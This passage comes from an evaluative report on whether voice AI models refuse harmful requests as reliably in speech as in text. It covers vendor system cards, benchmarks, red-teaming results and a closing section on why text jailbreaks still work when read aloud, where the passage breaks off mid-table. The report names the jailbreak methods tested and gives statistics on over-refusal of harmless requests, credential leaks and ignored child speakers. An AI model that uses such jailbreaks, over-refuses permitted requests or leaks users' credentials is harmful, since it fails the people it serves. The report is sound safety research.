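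The 2026 scores cannot be compared with those from 2024. In the 2024 appendix, GPT-4o's voice model scored 1.0 in speech on both violent and non-violent illicit requests. Willison (2026), who had preview access to GPT-Live, wrote that the voice mode it replaced was based on a model from the GPT-4o era. That voice mode scored 0.63 on illicit behaviour in the new synthetic test. The score was probably lower because OpenAI had moved from a general stock of written safety tests to prompts aimed at the model's weak points, rather than because the model's safety had collapsed. The model may also have changed, since OpenAI used the latest versions of its older models for the comparison. For the same reasons, GPT-Live-1's 0.97 is not evidence of a decline from 1.0.

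The GPT-Live card doesn't measure a text-speech safety gap either, because every column is for a voice model. A new voice model can be much safer than an old one and still be less safe than the text model a customer could use instead. OpenAI could have added a text column with little extra work, since it had written all the synthetic prompts as text before converting them to speech. OpenAI comes closest to claiming equal safety when it says the system-level safeguards are "designed to be on par with the existing safety stack for text models". This is a design goal for the filters and monitoring, and OpenAI published no measurement of whether they meet it.

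OpenAI's index of its cards, *Deployment safety*, also lists one for GPT-Live-1.1. That card is the starting point for a buyer of that model, since the July scores apply only to GPT-Live-1 and its mini version.

### Single requests and long conversations

Alibaba published more detail about how it built its speech tests. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026), a technical report from the company's Token Foundry group, gives safety results for two versions of Alibaba's voice model and two competitors, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 and SeedDuplex. All the models received speech and answered in text.

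The single requests came from Do-Not-Answer, a public collection of requests that a model should decline. Alibaba used 939 in English and 2,726 in Chinese. It also wrote 200 multi-turn conversation attacks in each language. The table gives failure rates for both kinds of test, so lower is better. For single requests, the failure rate is 100% minus the published pass rate.

| Failure rate (%) | Single requests, English | Single requests, Chinese | Multi-turn attacks, English | Multi-turn attacks, Chinese |
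|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 11.4 | 18.4 | 30.0 | 42.0 |
| SeedDuplex 1.2.6.1 | 22.0 | 30.5 | 89.5 | 91.5 |
| Qwen-Audio-3.0-Realtime | 8.2 | 16.5 | 63.5 | 80.5 |
| Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime | 5.0 | 9.4 | 23.5 | 26.0 |

The older Qwen model failed less often than GPT-Realtime-2 on single requests in both languages, but about twice as often under multi-turn attack. A low failure rate on single spoken requests is therefore weak evidence that a product will be safe in longer conversations.

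The newest Qwen model did best in all four columns, but its lead over GPT-Realtime-2 is more certain in some than in others. With 200 attacks per language, the difference on the Chinese attacks is 16 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 25 if the two sets of results are treated as separate groups. On the English attacks it is 6.5 points, with an interval of about −2 to 15, so the two models may be equally vulnerable to them. Alibaba acknowledges that it has no confidence intervals across its tests and did not check whether test items had leaked into the training data. It ran GPT-Realtime-2 at the default low reasoning effort, so the results may not apply at higher settings.

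Alibaba also sorted the single- and multi-turn cases into ten kinds of risk. Its new model passed more often than GPT-Realtime-2 in every category except adult content, where GPT-Realtime-2 led by less than a percentage point. The gap was widest in conversations where a user treats the model as a person or becomes emotionally dependent on it, with Alibaba's model passing 86.6% of the time and GPT-Realtime-2 71.6%. For mental health crises, the pass rates were 85.7% and 74.7%. Both models did comparatively badly in conversations about a user's emotional state, where a plain refusal is seldom the right answer.

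None of these safety tests had a written counterpart, although Alibaba could have run one. It gave the same four models a typed test of instruction-following, and the Do-Not-Answer requests were originally text. A matched test would be particularly useful because of how Alibaba trained the model. In one stage, the voice model answers a spoken request, and a text model receives the written version and scores the answer piece by piece. The voice model then learns to move towards the text model's preferences. Like the paired training of Qwen3.5-Omni, this could carry refusals over to speech. But Alibaba says the text model supplies knowledge, reasoning, instructions and tool decisions, without mentioning refusals, and its results do not separate the effect of this stage from the rest of the training.

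### What red-teamers did

Fixed tests can't adapt when a model refuses, so developers also hire people to attack their models. For GPT-4o, OpenAI used more than 100 outside red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, from March to June 2024. In the first phase, ten people tested early versions of the model in single exchanges. In another, 30 people tested early safety measures, some in longer conversations. The last two phases had 65 people each, and testers talked to the model in real time only in the final one. OpenAI turned some of the red-teamers' findings into repeatable tests and sometimes reused their data with other voices.

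OpenAI began its red-teaming of GPT-Live with a version that had no safety training, to establish a baseline, then ran two more rounds as it added safeguards. The early results led it to concentrate on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. In other areas, including voice cloning and impersonation, the model already followed OpenAI's policies. OpenAI concluded from the later rounds that its fixes were robust. It did not publish the number of testers, attempts or successful attacks, so a buyer cannot tell how often its red-teamers still found problems.

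Alibaba published a count in *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime*. Five testers each held one multi-turn session on each of the ten risk categories, changing tactics in response to the model's replies, and an automatic judge scored the 50 sessions. The Qwen model passed 46 (92%) and GPT-Realtime-2 passed 48 (96%), the reverse of their order in the automated attacks. The 95% Wilson intervals are about 81% to 97% and 87% to 99%, so the difference is too small to rank the two models.

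The human attackers also succeeded less often than Alibaba's prepared attacks, which worked about a quarter of the time on the same Qwen model. Alibaba does not explain the difference, but the prepared attacks may have been stronger than what five people could devise in one session per topic. For a buyer, this means that testing by human red-teamers is not necessarily the harder test.

### Risks that exist only in sound

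Some kinds of misbehaviour, such as identifying a stranger from a recording, have no written equivalent, so tests that compare spoken prompts with written versions will miss them. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify speakers by voice while still answering questions about what they say. The model should name Abraham Lincoln as the source when an unknown person says "four score and seven years ago", but decline to name a celebrity who says an ordinary sentence. The released model correctly refused 98% of requests to identify a speaker, up from 83% in an early version, and correctly answered 83% of legitimate requests, up from 70%.

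GPT-4o was less reliable when asked to infer other things from a voice. OpenAI wanted it to refuse to guess a speaker's intelligence and to hedge when asked about an accent. It did so 84% of the time, up from 60%.

OpenAI also tested whether GPT-4o's refusals depended on who was speaking. It used three of ChatGPT's preset voices and 27 voices collected from English speakers in many countries, and found no overall variation. OpenAI generated the spoken requests in the 27 voices by feeding samples of them to its text-to-speech system, so the result covers English accents and the sound of different voices but not mood or background noise.

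OpenAI reported anecdotal evidence that GPT-4o became less safe with poor-quality audio, background noise, echo, or deliberate or accidental interruptions. It listed this among the problems whose countermeasures were new or unfinished, and gave no rates. Two years later, OpenAI included audio-specific disturbances and child-like voices in its red-teaming of GPT-Live, but published no results for them. For a buyer whose customers will call from cars or kitchens, the lack of figures is probably the most important omission in either system card.

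Alibaba came closer to measuring these conditions. In *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime*, the new model responded to background speech in 13% of trials, compared with 73% for its predecessor and 72% for GPT-Realtime-2. This matters for safety if a television or a bystander can give the model instructions. But Alibaba did not test whether background speech made the models less likely to refuse harmful requests, and it acknowledges that more testing with real recordings is needed.

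A spoken answer may also influence people differently from a written one. Red-teamers worried that GPT-4o would make false information more persuasive if it spoke with emotion. OpenAI measured the model's effect on political preferences in a study with more than 3,800 participants. GPT-4o's audio clips shifted opinion 78% as much as clips recorded by people, and its conversations 65% as much as conversations with people. After a week, the effects had almost vanished. OpenAI rated the persuasion risk as low for voice and marginally medium for text, but it used different study designs for the two, so the ratings do not show that GPT-4o was less persuasive in speech.

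### Documents without safety scores

Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live lists automated tests, evaluations by specialist teams, red-teaming and a review before release, and names six kinds of content that the company's policies aim to prevent. The card gives no scores from this work and doesn't compare speech with text. For risks and mitigations, it refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card, which Google DeepMind last updated on 18 November 2025, according to its index, *Model cards*. Flash Live came out four months later, so the older card can't contain its results.

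Google had a method for running such a comparison. Google DeepMind converted a written benchmark to speech to measure how well Flash Live operates travel-booking software, and published the score, 90.8%. OpenAI had used the same technique for safety tests in 2024. The capability results also suggest that a single safety score might not have been enough. On a test of spoken reasoning, Flash Live scored 95.9% with its thinking set to high and 70.5% with it set to minimal. If refusals also vary with this setting, even by much less, a buyer would need to know which setting the safety teams used.

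Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) has no safety scores either. These models translate or transcribe speech, so their refusal rates matter less than an assistant's. But Google lists conversational agents among the uses for its transcription models, and in a cascade a transcription error can change whether the text model refuses. Google warns in the card that language detection can struggle with non-native accents and rapid switches between languages, but this warning applies to the translation model.

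For the most severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, both companies base their assessments on capability. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, tested in its strongest reasoning mode, did not reach the danger thresholds in the company's safety framework, and concluded that the less capable Flash Live was unlikely to reach them. That is a reasonable argument about what a model is able to do, but not about how reliably it refuses. A less capable model can easily be more likely to give a dangerous explanation that both models are able to produce.

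OpenAI judged that GPT-Live could not plausibly reach its "High" risk level when working alone. But GPT-Live can pass questions to a stronger model, and the safety of those answers depends on that model's safeguards. A buyer therefore needs evidence about both models, and about whether risky requests reliably reach the one with the stronger protection.

GPT-Realtime-2 is harder to assess from OpenAI's own statements. In its launch announcement, OpenAI describes monitoring and usage policies but gives no safety scores and mentions no system card. *Model Drop*, a newsletter post about the launch, reports that OpenAI published a system card and kept the model's risk classification at "Medium". That classification comes from OpenAI's framework for catastrophic risks, so even if the post is right, a buyer could not use it to judge how often the model answers ordinary harmful requests. Alibaba's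 report is more useful on that point, although Alibaba is a competitor and chose the tests.

Buyers of Google's newer models will need newer documents. Google DeepMind's index includes a Gemini 3.8 Audio card, dated 24 September 2026, that covers Gemini 3.8 Live and its Extended Thinking version. The newest entry in the index is dated 5 November, and Gemini 4 Live came out on 2 December.

### Who published what

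The table covers documents from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba only, so it is no evidence about what Amazon, Anthropic, Meta or xAI have published.

| Model and document date | Safety scores for speech | Same requests in writing | Human red-teaming | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** (OpenAI, August 2024) | Yes | Yes, in two sets of results that disagree | More than 100 people in four phases; no attack success rates | Number of requests; comprehension check; rates for noise and interruptions |
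| **Gemini 3.1 Flash Live** (Google, March 2026) | None | No | Mentioned without results | All safety results; thinking setting used |
| **GPT-Realtime-2** (OpenAI's launch announcement, May 2026) | None from OpenAI; Alibaba published some | No | Not mentioned | All safety results |
| **GPT-Live-1 and mini** (OpenAI, July 2026) | Yes, compared with older voice models | No | Three rounds; no attack success rates | Text column; number of prompts; results for altered audio |
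| **Gemini 3.5 Audio** (Google, August 2026) | None | No | Mentioned without results | All safety results |
| **Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime** (Alibaba, September 2026) | Yes, including multi-turn attacks | No | Five people, 50 sessions; 92% passed | Text column; confidence intervals; safety tests with noise |

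## What independent tests find when a request is written and when it is spoken

Most voice models released since 2025 refuse harmful requests made without a jailbreak about as often when the requests are spoken as when they are written, though some older models did not. Researchers have found larger drops in safety from text to speech when a model has to do something other than refuse a harmful request, such as keep a password private or notice that the speaker is a child.

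### Twelve models on the same 246 requests

*JALMBench*, by Peng, Liu and colleagues, compares 12 models dating from 2023 to early 2025. Most of its 245,355 recordings are jailbreaks, and it uses only 246 plain requests to compare writing with speech. The team took these from four public collections and removed duplicates and anything that was not really harmful. They used Google's text-to-speech software to record each one in a neutral American voice. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the team counted a 4 or 5 as unsafe.

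The last column of the table gives each model's accuracy on 455 spoken multiple-choice questions, which the team used to test general ability.

| Model | Unsafe in writing (%) | Unsafe in speech (%) | Gap (points) | Spoken quiz (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Omni | 9.6 | 58.9 | +49.3 | 27.3 |
| VITA-1.0 | 12.6 | 41.5 | +28.9 | 29.9 |
| Freeze-Omni | 9.8 | 13.0 | +3.2 | 30.8 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 0.8 | 3.3 | +2.5 | 88.6 |
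| DiVA | 5.3 | 7.7 | +2.4 | 36.0 |
| VITA-1.5 | 12.6 | 14.6 | +2.0 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.1 | 5.7 | +1.6 | 87.0 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 18.7 | 19.5 | +0.8 | 52.5 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 6.9 | 7.3 | +0.4 | 44.2 |
| SALMONN | 38.2 | 38.6 | +0.4 | 2.6 |
| SpeechGPT | 29.8 | 20.7 | −9.1 | 3.3 |
| Spirit LM | 56.1 | 27.2 | −28.9 | 9.7 |
| **Average** | **17.0** | **21.5** | **+4.5** | **40.3** |

Few of these models have a gap close to the 4.5-point average. Without LLaMA-Omni and VITA-1.0, the average unsafe rate is 18.2% for written requests and 15.8% for spoken ones, so speech looks safer. Without SpeechGPT and Spirit LM as well, the rates are 12.1% for written requests and 13.7% for spoken ones. Each of the remaining eight models responded unsafely to between one and eight more of the 246 requests when they were spoken. Eight small differences in the same direction are probably not all due to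 chance, but the models were tested on the same recordings, so the results are not independent.

The gaps may also be a little too small. Six of the models, including GPT-4o-Audio and LLaMA-Omni, needed some audio to run, so the team attached a second of silence to each typed request. Savoldi and colleagues paired written requests with silence or background noise and found that audio alone made problematic answers more common. If the silence had the same effect here, it raised the written rates.

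Using a synthetic voice does not seem to have affected the results much. Six people recorded all 246 requests, and the average unsafe rate for their recordings was within one percentage point of the rate for the synthetic ones.

### Mishearing and missing safety training

*JALMBench* attributes the lower spoken rates of two outliers, SpeechGPT and Spirit LM, to their poor performance with audio, and the higher spoken rates of the other two, LLaMA-Omni and VITA-1.0, to too little safety training on audio.

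The quiz results partly support the first explanation. Guessing among four options would give 25%, and both SpeechGPT and Spirit LM scored under 10%, presumably because they often failed to choose an option. But SALMONN scored even lower and was just as unsafe in speech as in writing. LLaMA-Omni scored barely above guessing and still gave unsafe answers to 145 of the 246 spoken requests. The benchmark doesn't test whether models understood the requests themselves, and the quiz is a poor substitute because a request of about 12 words is easier to follow than a 19-second exam question.

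The second explanation fits LLaMA-Omni well. Its developers built it on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a text model with safety training, and it still refused most of the written requests. One possible cause is later training on harmless examples, which *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found can suppress refusals while leaving a model's ability to detect harm intact. In LLaMA-Omni, any such loss of refusals must have affected mainly speech.

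The team also looked for a cause in how sound enters each model. Seven of the open models receive audio as continuous embeddings, like the end-to-end model described earlier. The other three receive discrete tokens, which are codes from a fixed list that the model processes much like pieces of words. The team plotted the final-layer activations of three models. In LLaMA-Omni, harmful and harmless requests fell into one cluster when spoken but separated clearly when written. In GLM-4-Voice, which uses discrete tokens, written and spoken requests overlapped. The team concluded that discrete tokens, combined with training on interleaved text and audio, are the most promising route to safe voice models.

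The results don't establish that conclusion, and a buyer can't predict how safe a model will be in speech from how it encodes sound alone. SpeechGPT and Spirit LM, the other two models with discrete tokens, have very different unsafe rates for written and spoken requests, while five of the seven models with continuous embeddings have gaps of 3.2 points or less. The result for GLM-4-Voice is also uncertain. The benchmark's comparison of different voices gives its unsafe rate on the same standard recordings as 26.4%, not 19.5%, which would make its gap 7.7 points. The gap also shrank from 28.9 points in VITA-1.0 to 2.0 in VITA-1.5, although both use continuous embeddings. VITA-1.5 is built on a different language model, so this comparison doesn't isolate the cause either.

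The team then tried five simple defences on the spoken requests. Two are filters that check the text of the answer, and three are written instructions telling the model to refuse harmful requests.

| Defence | Unsafe answers to plain spoken requests (%) | Average including eight kinds of jailbreak (%) | Spoken quiz (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5 | 53.7 | 40.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 (filter) | 0.4 | 35.7 | 40.2 |
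| Azure AI Content Safety (filter) | 12.6 | 43.1 | 40.1 |
| JailbreakBench (instruction) | 11.9 | 43.7 | 38.1 |
| FigStep (instruction) | 9.2 | 40.5 | 38.0 |
| AdaShield (instruction) | 9.4 | 34.1 | 34.0 |

With Llama Guard 3 in place, models gave unsafe answers to only 0.4% of plain spoken requests on average, so they could be at most 0.4 points less safe in speech than in writing. Checking the answer's text thus closes the gap even for models with little safety training on audio, though it does much less against jailbreaks. The quiz probably understates how much all five defences reduce the models' usefulness, because its general-knowledge questions rarely resemble harmful requests and so would not reveal most over-refusal. Even on this quiz, AdaShield sharply lowered some models' scores, with DiVA's falling from 36.0% to 9.7%.

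### Newer models

In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models in English and Chinese. Their set of plain harmful requests has 8,708 items across the two languages and covers 20 kinds of harm. Each request appears as text, as clean synthetic speech, and as "diverse" speech with varied voices and some background sound. The team discarded any recording if a speech recogniser got more than 5% of the words wrong. DeepSeek-V3 judged the answers, and a safe redirection counted as a refusal.

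| Refusal of plain harmful requests (%) | English, written | English, clean speech | Chinese, written | Chinese, clean speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 99.4 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 96.3 |
| Mimo-Audio | 93.3 | 94.3 | 93.3 | 92.4 |
| Mimo-Audio, thinking | 94.4 | 95.3 | 96.7 | 98.1 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.0 | 98.2 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni, thinking | 98.6 | 98.4 | 98.7 | 98.9 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | – | 97.0 | – | 97.2 |
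| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3 | 92.2 | 89.1 | 88.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.5 | 92.1 | 90.5 | 93.5 |

The open models and GPT-4o-Audio refused more than 91% of the requests in every condition. No model's refusal rate fell by more than two percentage points between writing and clean speech, but GPT-4o-Audio was not tested on written requests, so its refusal rates for the two can't be compared. The largest fall with diverse speech was 4.4 points, for Gemini 3 Flash in Chinese.

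Gemini 3 Pro stands out because it refused far more often in English speech than in English text. Wang and colleagues noticed a similar pattern with jailbreaks, where models tended to write longer and more detailed unsafe answers to text but fell back on short refusals in audio. That could explain the result for plain requests too. Mishearing probably doesn't, because Gemini 3 Pro recognised 97.8% of the English spoken items as unsafe when asked directly. (All the items were unsafe, so a model that always answered "unsafe" would score 100%.)

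This part of the benchmark has no harmless requests to compare these high refusal rates against, so some of the refusals that count as safe in the table may reflect general caution. Ceccatelli and colleagues found that Qwen3-Omni refused 19.4% of harmless spoken requests in a single language, GPT-4o 11.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 22.5%. Voxtral refused only 2.0% of these harmless requests, but it had the highest unsafe rate of the eight models that Savoldi and colleagues tested, at 21.9%.

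Other teams have also found that current models mostly resist plain requests. Chen and colleagues tested five omni-models and reported low success rates for such requests in both text and audio. Savoldi and colleagues used human voices and found unsafe rates of 2.6% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 3.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.4% for Qwen3-Omni. Across all eight models they tested, though, they saw signs that problematic answers became more common when the harmful words were spoken instead of typed. Their spoken requests came with a short typed follow-up question, so this is evidence about mixed input more than speech alone.

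An early test of GPT-4o has mainly historical value. In June 2024, Ying, Liu and colleagues tried 40 plain requests, ten in each of four categories (*Unveiling the Safety of GPT-4o*, 2024). OpenAI did not yet offer an audio interface for developers, so they played synthetic recordings to the ChatGPT phone app and judged the answers by hand. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to two of the written requests and none of the spoken ones. With only 40 requests, finding no unsafe spoken answers is compatible with a true rate of up to 9%. OpenAI did not release Advanced Voice Mode to its first users until the end of July, so the app was probably still using the older cascade. If so, the test compared typed text with transcribed text.

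### Why the results disagree

Two tests of Qwen2-Audio gave very different results. In *JALMBench*, its gap between written and spoken requests is 0.4 points, or a single request. Aloufi and colleagues counted only the requests that the model had understood and reported a "cross-modal safety inconsistency" of about 31% for Qwen2-Audio and 22% for Phi-4-Multimodal. They describe this measure as the relative loss of safety between text and audio, but give no formula and no rates for written requests to compare with the spoken ones.

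The 31% could describe gaps of very different sizes. Qwen2-Audio gave unsafe answers to 11.4% of the spoken requests it understood. If 31% is the relative rise in unsafe answers, the written rate was about 8.7%, less than three points lower. If it is the relative fall in refusals, the refusal rate dropped 21 points, from about 67% in writing to the reported 46% in speech, although many of the lost refusals could have become harmless answers. The judge's safety grades often differed from a human expert's, so the grading alone could also have produced a difference of a few points.

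The age of the models explains much of the disagreement between benchmarks. *JALMBench* found its largest gap between text and speech in a model from 2024, while all the models that *VoxSafeBench* tested in both forms are from 2025. Newer models also tend to be safer overall. In the test by Savoldi and colleagues, the unsafe rate was 10.9% for the older Qwen2-Audio and 3.4% for Qwen3-Omni.

How well a model understands a request matters most for weak models, and it can reverse the apparent effect of changing the language. When *JALMBench* translated its spoken requests into nine other languages, the average unsafe rate fell from 22.1% in English to between 6.5% (Russian) and 18.9% (Chinese). Savoldi and colleagues found the opposite, with a rate of 5.1% in English and 10.0% in the other four languages they tested. *JALMBench* suggests that the models it tested had too little training in languages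 other than English, and the individual results fit this. LLaMA-Omni's unsafe rate fell from 58.9% in English to 6.1% in Korean. But GPT-4o-Audio's rose from 3.3% to 7.7% in Arabic, and Qwen2-Audio's from 7.3% to 27.2% in Portuguese. A model that can follow a language may still lack safety training in it, so a low unsafe rate in a new language is evidence of safety only if the model understood the requests.

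The mix of topics in a test can change a model's average rate of unsafe answers by several percentage points. Phi-4-Multimodal gave unsafe answers to 1.1% of the spoken requests it understood about controversial topics and 18.6% of those about animal abuse, so it would look much less safe in a test with more requests about animal abuse.

The way a judge treats borderline answers can also change the measured rate of unsafe answers. Savoldi and colleagues put these answers in a separate category, "controversial", which contained 13.2% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers. The model's rate of bad answers is 3.1% if that category is excluded and 16.3% if it is included. *JALMBench* uses a fairly lenient threshold, under which an answer that engages with a harmful request but contains no clearly prohibited content gets a score of 3 and counts as safe. Aloufi and colleagues counted even risky answers with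 warnings as unsafe.

### Which models have a gap on plain requests

The evidence shows that LLaMA-Omni and VITA-1.0 give unsafe answers more often when a request is spoken than when it is written. Out of 246 requests, LLaMA-Omni gave about 24 unsafe answers when the requests were written and 145 when they were spoken, while VITA-1.0's unsafe answers rose from 31 to 102. *JALMBench* does not publish each request's pair of results, but both increases would be highly significant on the exact McNemar test however the results were paired. Mishearing can't explain increases this large.

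Spirit LM gave fewer unsafe answers to spoken requests than to written ones, and SpeechGPT did too, though less clearly. Both models seem to have understood speech badly, so these results don't establish that either refuses more reliably when a request is spoken.

The results for GPT-4o don't settle whether it is less safe in speech than in text. In *JALMBench*, GPT-4o-Audio gave two unsafe answers to written requests and eight to spoken ones. The exact test gives p = 0.03 if both requests that drew unsafe answers in writing also did so in speech, and about 0.11 if neither did. OpenAI's own two sets of results disagree on which form is safer. Most of this evidence is compatible with either a gap of two or three points or no gap.

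Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3-Omni, Kimi-Audio and Mimo-Audio lost no more than two points of safety in clean speech compared with text, in either language. Gemini 3 Pro was safer in speech than in text on their requests. Gemini 3 Flash may have a small safety gap in Chinese when the audio is varied. The results for Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal remain unsettled because the only test that suggests a substantial gap does not show its size.

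None of these studies ran a matched test of GPT-Live or Gemini 4 Live. For GPT-Realtime-2, the results of Savoldi and colleagues set a rough upper limit on the unsafe rate for speech. About a quarter of their test items used speech, and the unsafe rate over all items was 1.1%. If every unsafe answer had come from the spoken items, the rate for speech would be about 4.4%. The real limit is somewhat higher because this model often misunderstood what it was asked.

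### Private details and harmless words

A small gap between text and speech on harmful requests does not guarantee a small gap on other requests. Wang and colleagues also gave models a credential, such as an account number or an API key, and asked them to repeat, format, check or save it. The benchmark counts any restatement of the credential as a leak. That standard is debatable, since a caller who reads out a card number may just want to hear it read back. But the same standard applies to text and speech, so the two results can still be compared.

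Gemini 3 Pro leaked the credential in 23.9% of cases in writing, 77.7% in clean speech and 81.2% in diverse speech. For private matters such as health or relationships, its leak rate rose from 8.0% in writing to 37.3% in clean speech. Gemini 3 Flash also leaked more in speech on both tests. When asked, it identified 98.0% of the English spoken credentials as sensitive, so it had evidently detected them in the audio, yet it leaked 88.8% of them.

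In tests by Wang and colleagues, only the Gemini models leaked credentials more often in speech than in writing, although the paper presents credentials as a general exception to the rule that text safeguards carry over to speech. Gemini 3 Pro was over three times as likely to leak a credential in speech, even though it refused more harmful requests when they were spoken. All the open models leaked slightly fewer credentials in speech, but they leaked at least 60% in both. Both Gemini models were also less even-handed in speech when asked to choose between two people who differed only in a trait such as sex or race. On English questions about competence, Gemini 3 Pro stayed neutral 69.3% of the time in text and 53.2% in speech.

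In another part of the benchmark, the words are harmless and the risk comes from the speaker or their surroundings. One example is a child who asks how to use a power drill. A text version would lose the child's voice, so Wang and colleagues gave three text models the same words with a note such as "The speaker is a child" and used the safest result as the comparison. To count as safe, a response had to mention the risk and then warn or decline. The voice models also received a general reminder to consider the speaker and the background.

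| Responses that recognised the risk (%) | Child speaking | Slurred speech | Child in the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Audio | 0.0 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.5 | 12.6 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-Omni, thinking | 18.5 | 25.9 | 49.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.3 | 40.3 | 32.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.5 | 76.1 | 42.5 |
| Text models with a written note | 92.5 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

In many cases the models could detect the difference. Qwen3-Omni identified the speaker as a child in 90.0% of recordings when asked directly, but took this into account in only 0.5% of its answers. Adding a written note that the speaker was a child raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 39.5% to 85.0%. Wang and colleagues call this a speech grounding gap, meaning that the model can recognise the cue and can produce the right response but doesn't connect them. Weaker models such as Mimo-Audio often failed to recognise that the speaker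 was a child.

Some models did better at protecting privacy when other people were within earshot. Gemini 3 Pro warned the user or held back in 94.3% of such cases, and GPT-4o-Audio in 8.3%. Wang and colleagues repeated this test and the one with a child in the background using human speakers, and the average scores changed by less than three points. They did not repeat the tests of child speakers or slurred speech with human speakers. The scoring is strict, because a cautious answer that never mentions the child gets no credit.

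Hearing the speaker's voice can make systems safer even when their scores are low. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) tested 28 systems on decisions that a speaker's voice should change. The 23 that could also work from a transcript acted unsafely 12 percentage points less often when they heard the audio, with no increase in unnecessary caution. On the same protective decisions, the four leading systems still acted unsafely 15 percentage points more often than human volunteers.

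Commercial products can also give less protective advice in speech than in text when the words themselves describe an injury. In July 2026, Lee, Lee and colleagues (*Not the Same Protector*, 2026) gave Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok one account of about 120 words. In it, a distressed person describes being hurt in a fight. Ten speakers recorded the spoken version. In the typed chats, all four products told the user to get medical care in all 30 runs. In the voice apps, Claude and Gemini did so 25 times, GPT 21 times and Grok 10 times.

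Shorter spoken answers explain part of this. Grok's typical reply had 388 words in text and 42 in speech. But GPT left out the advice in nine of the 30 spoken runs even though its spoken and written replies were about equally long. The voice apps may be partly responsible, since all four providers' models gave the advice every time when Lee and colleagues reached them through a developer interface. Claude's interface didn't accept audio, so it received a transcript and measurements of the voice instead. However, the apps and interfaces ran different models. Every run also used the same story, so the study can't show how often the advice would be missing in other emergencies.

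## Why written jailbreaks often still work when read aloud

Most recent voice models refuse a plain harmful request about as often in speech as in writing, but a determined user will also try jailbreaks. Researchers have written many jailbreaks for text models, and text-to-speech software can turn any of them into a recording. A read-aloud jailbreak is one written for text and converted to speech with its words unchanged. Four of the eight kinds of jailbreak in *JALMBench* began as text.

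In February 2026, Chen and colleagues, most of them at the University of Oxford, published an explanation of why these recordings work, which they revised in May. They argue that the more closely a model maps speech and text to the same internal representation, the more its weaknesses in text reappear in speech. They call this the "alignment curse", where "alignment" means the match between speech and text inside the model, not between a model's behaviour and human values. Developers want a close match because it lets a voice model use what the underlying text model has learned. If the argument is right, the training that produces the match also carries over the text model's vulnerabilities.

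### The theorem

The argument starts from two sets of internal states. When a model receives a written jailbreak, its middle and later layers produce a state z, which is a list of numbers. The same jailbreak read aloud produces another state. Over a whole collection of jailbreaks, the written states have a distribution P_text and the spoken states a distribution P_audio. Chen and colleagues measure how far apart these are with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

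KL(P_audio ‖ P_text) = average over spoken states z of log(P_audio(z) ÷ P_text(z))

The logarithm is the natural one. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it has no upper limit. According to the theorem, if the divergence is at most d, the chance of an unsafe answer differs between speech and writing by at most the square root of d/2:

if KL(P_audio ‖ P_text) ≤ d, then |Pr_audio(unsafe) − Pr_text(unsafe)| ≤ √(d/2)

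The proof starts from the probability f(z) that the model, in state z, goes on to give an unsafe answer. The unsafe rate is the average of f over the spoken states for speech, and over the written states for writing. Because f always lies between 0 and 1, these two averages differ by at most the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of states. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits that distance to √(KL/2).

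An invented example shows that the difference can match the limit to two decimal places. Suppose a model has only two possible states and always answers unsafely in the first and never in the second. Half of the written jailbreaks and 60% of the spoken ones produce the first state, so the unsafe rates differ by 0.10. The divergence is 0.6 × log(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.5), or about 0.02, so the theorem limits the difference to about 0.10.

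The theorem limits the difference between two probabilities to √(d/2), which reaches 1 at d = 2. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so from there upwards the theorem rules nothing out. Chen and colleagues call a divergence of 2 the "curse line", but the number comes from Pinsker's inequality, and a model's behaviour need not change at that point. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024), a statistics paper, lists a second inequality, by Bretagnolle and Huber, that limits the difference to √(1 − e^−d), which is below 1 for any finite d. It is little help in practice, because at d = 2 it still allows a difference of 0.93.

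### What happened when five models heard the jailbreaks

Chen and colleagues tested two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni, along with Qwen3-Omni, InteractiveOmni and GPT-4o-Audio. They used the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, then repeated the experiment with 100 from AdvBench. Three of their jailbreak methods, PAP, AutoDAN-Turbo and ReNeLLM, were designed for text, and the team tested each both as typed text and as synthetic speech. The other five, SSJ, Speech Editing, Dialogue Attack, VoiceJailbreak and Multi-AudioJail, were designed for audio. All eight need only black-box access. The team capped attacks at 20 queries per request where the method allowed it, so the results reflect repeated attempts rather than a single one.

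The main measure was StrongReject, which automatically scores the harmfulness of an answer from 0 to 1. Plain requests averaged 0.04 in writing and 0.05 in speech, so all the models had working refusals to begin with. The table gives each model's JailbreakBench scores for the three text methods, then the score for the audio-specific method that worked best against that model.

| Harmfulness score | PAP, written | PAP, read aloud | AutoDAN-Turbo, written | AutoDAN-Turbo, read aloud | ReNeLLM, written | ReNeLLM, read aloud | Best audio-specific |
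|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.66 |
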